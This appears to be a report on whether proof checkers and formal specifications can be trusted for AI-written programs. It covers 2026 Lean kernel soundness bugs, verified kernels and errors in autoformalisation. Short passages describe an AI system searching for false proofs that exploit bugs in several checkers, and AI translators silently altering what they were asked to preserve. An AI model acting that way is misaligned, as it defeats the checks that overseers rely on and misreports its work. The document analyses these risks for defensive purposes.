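A richer logic tends to need a larger kernel, but the kernel's size depends on how many constructions the logic takes as basic, not on how much it can prove. Standard set theory proves more than simple type theory, yet it needs only a short list of axioms.

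### The bugs of 2026

In March a researcher using Claude found seven soundness bugs in Rocq's kernel. The researcher also found two in Nanoda, an independent checker for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, but none in Lean's official kernel. Leonardo de Moura argued that several independent kernels would protect Lean, since a false proof would have to get past all of them.

In July, Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, fixed it on 22 July. According to the Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool the Lean FRO recommends for checking proofs from authors who may be dishonest.

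Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly apply one rule, halving the number if it is even and otherwise tripling it and adding one, you will eventually reach 1. Both Lean and Nanoda accepted the disproof, although it was wrong. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

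The kernel did not check the types of certain arguments in definitions of nested inductive types. In these, the type being defined appears inside another type, as when an invoice contains a list of further invoices. The fix adds the missing check. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) calls the bug a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Lean's ordinary front end performs the check, so only a program that sent definitions directly to the kernel could trigger the bug. However, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean FRO, 2026) notes that the bug could be exploited even when using comparator.

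The version of Nanoda that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and the current version had already fixed. The disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about Nanoda. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO suggested that models had simply become strong enough to find bugs of this kind.

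This episode weakens the usual argument for a second checker. If two kernels each accepted one false proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in a million would get past both. But that figure assumes the false proofs are random, and an AI system that keeps trying until both checkers accept its proof may find one that exploits a bug in each. The company's launcher for requirement E is exposed to this risk because the assistant writes both the program and the proof.

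Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and Nanoda caught all of them. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the release notes of 10 August, lists five definite soundness fixes, including those for Hulin's bug and the Collatz bug. Three of the five concern universes or inductive types. Another concerns variables that no definition has introduced, and the last concerns the system that divides Lean code into modules. Two of the bugs affected comparator. Later that month, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) tightened the rules for inductive types again.

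Bugs outside the kernel can also matter. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean reporting a nonsensical proof as correct because of a fault in a low-level function for cutting up text. The kernel's rules were sound, but the trusted base also includes the software the kernel depends on.

### Paulson's case for a smaller kernel

Two days after the Collatz fix, Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that the features behind such bugs need not be in a kernel. He points out that simple type theory starts from a little logic and a basic theory of functions, from which users can derive inductive types and recursive functions.

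For example, suppose that managers may approve payments, and that anyone who may approve payments can delegate this power to others. In Lean, a user would normally state these two rules as an inductive definition, and the kernel would supply a rule of induction. In simple type theory, we can define the authorised people as those who belong to every set that contains all the managers and everyone to whom a member has delegated. We then have to prove the rule of induction, that any property which all managers have, and which delegation passes on, holds for everyone authorised. Isabelle's tools construct such proofs automatically. If a bug makes a tool produce an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it, so the definition fails but no false theorem is accepted.

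Recursive functions take more work to define, because they require a proof that a function satisfying the recursive equations exists. Paulson describes this work as laborious, but Isabelle now does it automatically for a very wide range of functions.

Paulson also objects to storing proofs. In the 1970s Robin Milner designed a programming language in which "theorem" is a protected data type that only the kernel's functions can create. A system built this way can discard the proof once it has the theorem. Paulson compares stored proofs to a spare car towed on a trailer, and notes that the spare also broke down in July. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that Nanoda caught all of Selsam's bugs. People had gone looking for those bugs, so they are not quite the case Paulson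 had in mind, but they show that a second checker can reject false proofs that the first would accept.

Lean's developers chose their design partly because they want one language for programs and proofs. A kernel that evaluates recursive functions makes it easier to prove things about programs by running them. The developers also want to check proofs in isolation. *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022) explains that the usual argument for the soundness of Milner's design relies on the type system of the programming language's compiler. A stored proof can instead be checked by a kernel running in a separate process from the code that produced it. When some people suggested restricting which Lean programs can send definitions to the kernel, de Moura replied that an attacker could still write Lean's files directly or alter its memory. The kernel therefore has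 to reject bad definitions by itself.

Paulson's argument fits the August list well, since simple type theory has no universe levels and can keep inductive types outside the kernel. Simple type theory would not have prevented the bug about variables, because every kernel has to handle them, and Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. De Moura's point about isolation matters more when an untrusted AI system writes the proof. A company can have both the simpler logic and the isolation, since several proof assistants for simple type theory can export their proofs in a format called OpenTheory for a separate program to check.

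### More kernels, and verified ones

Lean's developers responded to the bugs by adding kernels. They already ran the Lean Kernel Arena, a website where anyone can submit a kernel and compare it with others on a shared set of tests. The tests include correct proofs, which a kernel should accept, and faulty ones, which it should reject. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* reports that one experimental kernel accepted 100 of 102 correct tests and rejected all 49 faulty ones. Such a score covers only the faults people have thought to test for. The developers added the Collatz exploit to the tests after it became public.

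Kernels that share code or a design can share bugs. Sonanoda is a modified copy of Nanoda. Lean4Lean had the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel. A kernel such as Kiota, which its developer wrote from scratch in Rust, is a better safeguard against shared bugs.

Verifying a proof checker can rule out programming mistakes that nobody has thought of. Candle, a version of HOL Light, is the most thoroughly verified proof assistant for simple type theory. Abrahamsson and his colleagues used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that every theorem Candle produces is true according to a formal account of the logic's meaning. The result covers the machine code that runs, because they compiled Candle with CakeML, a verified compiler. They also added a verified rule for fast computation. Abrahamsson writes that existing proof assistants either computed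 slowly and safely or relied on insecure methods for speed. A kernel can therefore use a faster method without losing its guarantee, if somebody proves that method correct.

Verifying a kernel for Lean's logic is harder. Carneiro reported that work on Lean4Lean had already uncovered one soundness bug in Lean. When the Collatz bug appeared, the Lean4Lean proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura says anyone trying to complete that part would have found the bug.

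By October another verified kernel had overtaken it. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which Claude wrote in Lean and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem states that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche can never accept one. On the whole of Mathlib, con-leche executes 31 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel, and with eight threads it finishes in about 100 seconds.

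The proof about con-leche has two obvious weak points. First, it assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Second, the official Lean kernel checked the proof, and bugs in that kernel prompted the work. Other kernels can recheck the proof, however, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* lists con-leche among the tests that Kiota accepted.

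A bug in Lean's compiler or arithmetic library could still make con-leche work incorrectly. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Con-ron runs on a different compiler and different libraries, which are unlikely to have the same bug. Lean now includes a command that checks a project with the official kernel and four others: Nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche and con-ron. The command also runs a copy of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted.

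The payments company's launcher could refuse to run the program unless all of these kernels accepted its proof. This adds little risk of rejecting a good proof, but it takes time, and proofs are growing quickly. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura writes that the current method of checking with external kernels does not scale to projects of that size.

### Moving a proof into a simpler logic

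Another option is to translate a proof into a logic with a smaller kernel and recheck it there. People then have to trust only the second kernel and the translation of the theorem's statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof. Abrahamsson built a verified checker for the OpenTheory format, so proofs from several systems for simple type theory can already be rechecked this way.

*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that Lean's theory and standard set theory with added inaccessible cardinals prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs, states and payments, and sets of numbers can encode infinite runs, so exact versions of A to D can be written as statements of this kind. Any of them with a proof in Lean therefore has a proof in set theory too, so a translation is possible in principle. The theorem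 does not limit the length of the set theory proof, and a computation that Lean's kernel does in one step might take millions of steps in set theory.

### Decidable languages have checkers with bugs too

A company that keeps its requirements in a decidable language still has to trust the program that checks them, because decidability means only that a correct algorithm exists. KANDOR's algorithm missed conclusions for years before anyone noticed, and the standard decision procedures for MITL were wrong for about two decades.

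The SMT solver cvc5 is a more current example. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a mistake in the part of cvc5 that handles finite fields. These are number systems with finitely many values, such as the remainders after division by a prime, so the satisfiability of quantifier-free formulas about them is decidable. But a misplaced overflow check made cvc5 unsound, which could have invalidated proofs that relied on it to verify cryptographic programs. TBTL found the bug while testing its own verifier, and fixed it.

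For requirement B, an incorrect "unsatisfiable" would hide a real violation. A tool that accepts the solver's answer without checking it includes the whole solver in its trusted base. Dafny works this way and also relies on its own translation of programs into formulas. Slides from the Lean FRO call Dafny's trusted base "vast".

A convenient verifier may no longer require trusting the solver. Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier, is built in Lean, whose automated tools produce proofs for the kernel to check. In preliminary results on the same slides, Velvet was about three times slower than Dafny before a redesign and faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks afterward. Solvers can also produce certificates themselves, as Sundance does with every "unsatisfiable" answer. The company could then keep the daily cap in linear arithmetic, where the solver is guaranteed to reach an answer, and trust a small checker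 to confirm it.

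## Does the formal statement say what people meant?

Even a perfect proof checker confirms only the formal statement it is given. If the company writes requirement C in a way that permits payments nobody approved, a correct proof of C will not prevent those payments. Somebody has to compare the formal statement with what people meant, and a program cannot do this alone because people's intentions are not a formal object. A more expressive language lets people state more requirements, but it can also give them more to read and fewer automatic ways to find mistakes.

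### Reading the statement of a theorem

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). He defines "Fermat's Last Theorem" in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts the definition, but the claim is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Anyone who tried to prove the claim would discover that mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is harder to notice. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the extreme value theorem, which states that a continuous function f on a non-empty compact set has a maximum, meaning that there is an x in the set such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. If a translator swaps the quantifiers, the statement becomes "for every y there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is trivially true because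 x can be y. Lean accepts proofs of both versions.

Buzzard's first question about a Lean project, especially one that AI wrote, is therefore whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. His second is whether the code compiles. When Anthropic showed him its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he declined to comment until he had compiled it himself. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* also asks whether the build includes the file with the main theorem, and whether the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A program can answer all of these questions except the one about the statement. The community requires a Lean expert to check the statement, unless Mathlib already contains a vetted version.

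An expert can usually read a statement quickly, but some statements depend on many definitions. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Axiom's theorem about finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

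That is reasonable for a classification, because if a faulty definition left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and so unprovable. The same reasoning gives little reassurance about safety requirements, because many mistakes make a requirement weaker and therefore easier to prove.

Sometimes the code proves a theorem other than the paper's main one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knows only that a paper comes with Lean code might assume that the code proves the main theorem.

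### When AI does the translating

Autoformalisation is the use of AI to translate ordinary language into a formal language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) calls it a practical reality and lists among its milestones a Meta project that formalised a large part of 26 textbooks. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) treats the same project as a failure. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the Lean statements matched the books. Lean users then read the statements themselves. One of them looked at a book for which Meta reported 56 per cent of the target statements as formalised, and could not find one formalised statement without a fatal error.

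AI translators also tend to correct mistakes without mentioning them. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight translators correct steps of mathematical reasoning and versions of the same steps altered to be wrong. One altered step was "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51", where the right answer is 45. A translator called Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is impossible and the false conclusion becomes provable. All four translators trained specifically for this task often made wrong steps provable, and the ones that handled correct steps best did this most often. General-purpose models did it much less.

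*LeanSide* (2026) reports a similar pattern in students' proofs. Experts judged that the system's Lean code misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. A common reason was that the code would not compile with the student's mistake in it, so the system corrected the mistake despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning. A system that formalizes a company's requirements needs to report such mistakes to the company.

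Most of Bastounis and colleagues' own examples concern proofs. OpenAI had published a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, both as a paper and in Lean. In one lemma of the paper, a bound uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker. Another bound has a different formula and derivation in Lean. These mismatches mean that the Lean code does not verify every step in the paper, but they do not cast doubt on the Lean theorem, which Bastounis and colleagues accept. For the payments company, a different proof of the same theorem is harmless as long as the theorem and its definitions are the ones it intended.

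### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of autoformalisation. Suppose a textbook picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is simple algebra if n exists, but r is undefined if the equation has a solution for every n. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark in that case.

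They prove that with nine or more unknowns, no program can decide for every polynomial whether n exists, even with an oracle for the halting problem. More complicated definitions of the same kind lead to even harder problems, without limit. They conclude that faithful autoformalisation is harder than the halting problem.

This is a worst-case result about all polynomials, so it does not show that any particular requirement is hard to translate. It also assumes that the translator must settle whether n exists. A translator could instead write "for every n, if n is the smallest number with this property, then …", which makes the assumption visible and leaves the question open. The translator could also ask the author for a proof that n exists. Requirements are usually difficult for other reasons, such as disagreement about what counts as "serious harm".

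The textbook example does expose a practical danger. A translator could define n with Lean's function sInf, which returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. If the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so the set is empty and the textbook's n does not exist. But sInf still returns 0, and Lean accepts the remark about r.

### One mistake in four languages

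The first half of requirement C is that no payment precedes its approval. An overly literal translator might reason that a payment nobody ever approves has no approval to precede, and so complies. In Lean, sInf could introduce this mistake by accident:

```lean
noncomputable def firstApproval (p : Payment) : Nat :=
  sInf {t | ApprovedAt p t}      -- 0 if nobody ever approves p

def NoEarlyPayment : Prop :=
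  ∀ p t, PaidAt p t → firstApproval p ≤ t
```

If nobody approves a payment, firstApproval is 0, which is never later than the time of payment. Lean compiles this without an error. Somebody could look for the mistake by trying to prove a consequence that ought to follow, such as "every payment made has an approval". The attempt will fail, but that alone does not show that the consequence does not follow. A person or an AI system could then prove that it does not by describing a case with one payment and no approvals. Such a case is easy to find here, but Lean does not guarantee that anyone will find one.

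In linear temporal logic, the mistaken version for a single payment is (F approved) → ((not paid) U approved), and the correct one is (not paid) W approved. A program can always decide whether two such formulas are equivalent and, if they are not, return a run that satisfies only one of them. In this case, it returns a run in which the assistant pays and nobody ever approves. The company can also find such a run without the correct formula, by checking whether the mistaken one implies "if nobody ever approves, the assistant never pays".

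A gate built from the mistaken formula would let the unapproved payment through and then block a manager's late approval, because the approval is the first event that breaks the formula.

For an SMT solver, the mistaken rule might be "if the payment is approved, the approval time is no later than the payment time". When asked for an unapproved payment that satisfies this rule, the solver returns one. If there were no such payment, the solver would have correctly reported that.

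A basic description logic has no built-in way to express the order of events, so the company would have to label each approval as timely or late. The mistaken concept becomes (ALL approval Timely), which also covers payments with no approval. A reasoner can decide whether (SOME approval) subsumes this concept, and it finds a payment with no approval as a counterexample.

The three decidable languages guarantee an answer to any question put to the solver about a formula, but somebody must still think of what to ask. The solver can help by listing several runs that the formula permits, so that a reader may notice one that looks wrong. Two people or AI systems can also translate the requirement independently and have the solver check whether their translations differ. This misses any mistake that both of them make.

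Comparing two versions in Lean takes a proof. In any language, equivalence can be misleading because, as Sosso and colleagues point out, two specifications are equivalent if nothing can satisfy either of them. The company should therefore also check that each specification can be satisfied, which a program can do automatically for LTL.

### Requirements that exclude too little

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes several ways a theorem can be true but useless. It may require too little of the result, assume something impossible, or hold only because the system never reaches the situation that matters. The second half of C, that every complaint eventually gets an answer, holds in any model where complaints never arrive. A model checker can detect this by testing whether a complaint can occur.

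*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translator that automatically checks whether each formula is satisfiable and non-trivial. Such checks catch only extreme mistakes. The mistaken version of C would pass both, because some runs satisfy it and others violate it.

Language models still make many subtler mistakes. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real documents, five times each. Depending on the model, 63 to 83 per cent of the formulas were correct. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 23 errors that let a formula be true when the requirement was violated. In one requirement, a system allows manual override except under two conditions. Models often wrote only that override is allowed when neither condition holds, which does not forbid it when one does.

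Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, tested models on descriptions of 897 distinct formulas and some rewritten versions of them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 69 per cent of the time, and success fell as the formulas grew more complex. The researchers had to rewrite 29 per cent of the English paraphrases, which other AI models had produced. These corrections raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points, so a good part of the apparent error came from the English.

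Correct syntax is poor evidence of correct meaning. In *LTLGuard* (2026), one configuration of a small model wrote syntactically valid formulas 92.8 per cent of the time but correct ones only 38.5 per cent of the time. Dantas and colleagues report that 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations had the right meaning on one benchmark for PDDL, a language for planning problems.

AI can get the system model wrong too. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a formal description of the consensus code in Etcd, a distributed database. Claude essentially reproduced the published description of the protocol. Its output passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

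### Testing a specification

People can test a specification much as they test a program. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had models write Verus specifications for 581 programming problems, then turned the specifications into code they could run on examples. A good specification accepts valid inputs and correct outputs, and rejects invalid inputs and wrong outputs. For instance, if a program must return the first position of a number in a sorted list, but the specification doesn't require the position to be the first, a list that contains the number three times will expose the mistake, because the specification will accept any of the three positions.

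The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed all the tests on 77.8 per cent of the problems. Models often failed to specify problems for which they could write a correct program. A language model asked to judge the specifications missed 26 per cent of the failures that the tests caught.

A specification can also avoid a wrong output by excluding the input that leads to it. A version of requirement B that covers only payments under £1,000 would permit any larger payment. *VerusEval* (2026) and *Spec-Harness* (2026) describe tests that penalise such exclusions.

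For C, three short runs would be enough to expose the mistake: approval then payment, payment then approval, and payment with no approval. The mistaken formula wrongly accepts the last. If C is written in LTL, a program can check any such run. Lean cannot simply run the version with sInf, so someone would have to prove what it implies for each example.

What the translator sees also affects the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for faulty programs. Some specifications let the faulty program pass verification, more often because the program had misled the model than because the specification was too weak. The company should therefore have the translator write the specification from the requirements before seeing the code.

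People who do not read formal languages can still take part in the review. Bayat and colleagues' system uses fixed rules to translate each formula back into English, then asks the user to confirm it. The mistaken version of C would read roughly "if approval eventually happens, there is no payment until approval", and an attentive reader may ask what happens if approval never comes. A language model might produce smoother English but could repeat the original misunderstanding.

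Another option is to show people several possible readings side by side. This can reveal an ambiguity, but the right reading may not be among them. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every admissible reading of 105 programming problems on which its earlier attempt had not matched the reference specification. Only 15 of its 290 candidates matched, though some of the references were wrong.

### When the stronger language is easier to read

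A weak language can make a specification harder to read by forcing people to encode what they mean indirectly. In one of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements, only the user who started a call may talk, and the others may only listen. The models often left out one of these two restrictions. Propositional LTL has no general way to refer to "the others", so a translator has to name each user or treat them all as one. In first-order logic, the translator can write the restriction on talking directly: for every user u, if u talks, then u started the call.

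The first half of C is also short in Lean if the translator avoids sInf:

```lean
∀ p t, PaidAt p t → ∃ s ≤ t, ApprovedAt p s
```

This means whenever the company makes a payment, somebody has approved it by then. It covers every payment, so nobody has to trust a program that generates a separate LTL formula for each one.

A short statement is easy to read only if its definitions are too. If ApprovedAt also counts approvals that a manager later withdrew, the line above permits payments the company meant to forbid, and a reader can't tell this from the line alone. The company's definitions can probably stay far shorter than those behind the classification of finite simple groups, at least for A to D. A reviewer could read the Lean version to understand the requirement and generate example runs from an LTL version limited to a few payments, provided somebody proves that the two versions agree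 in those cases.
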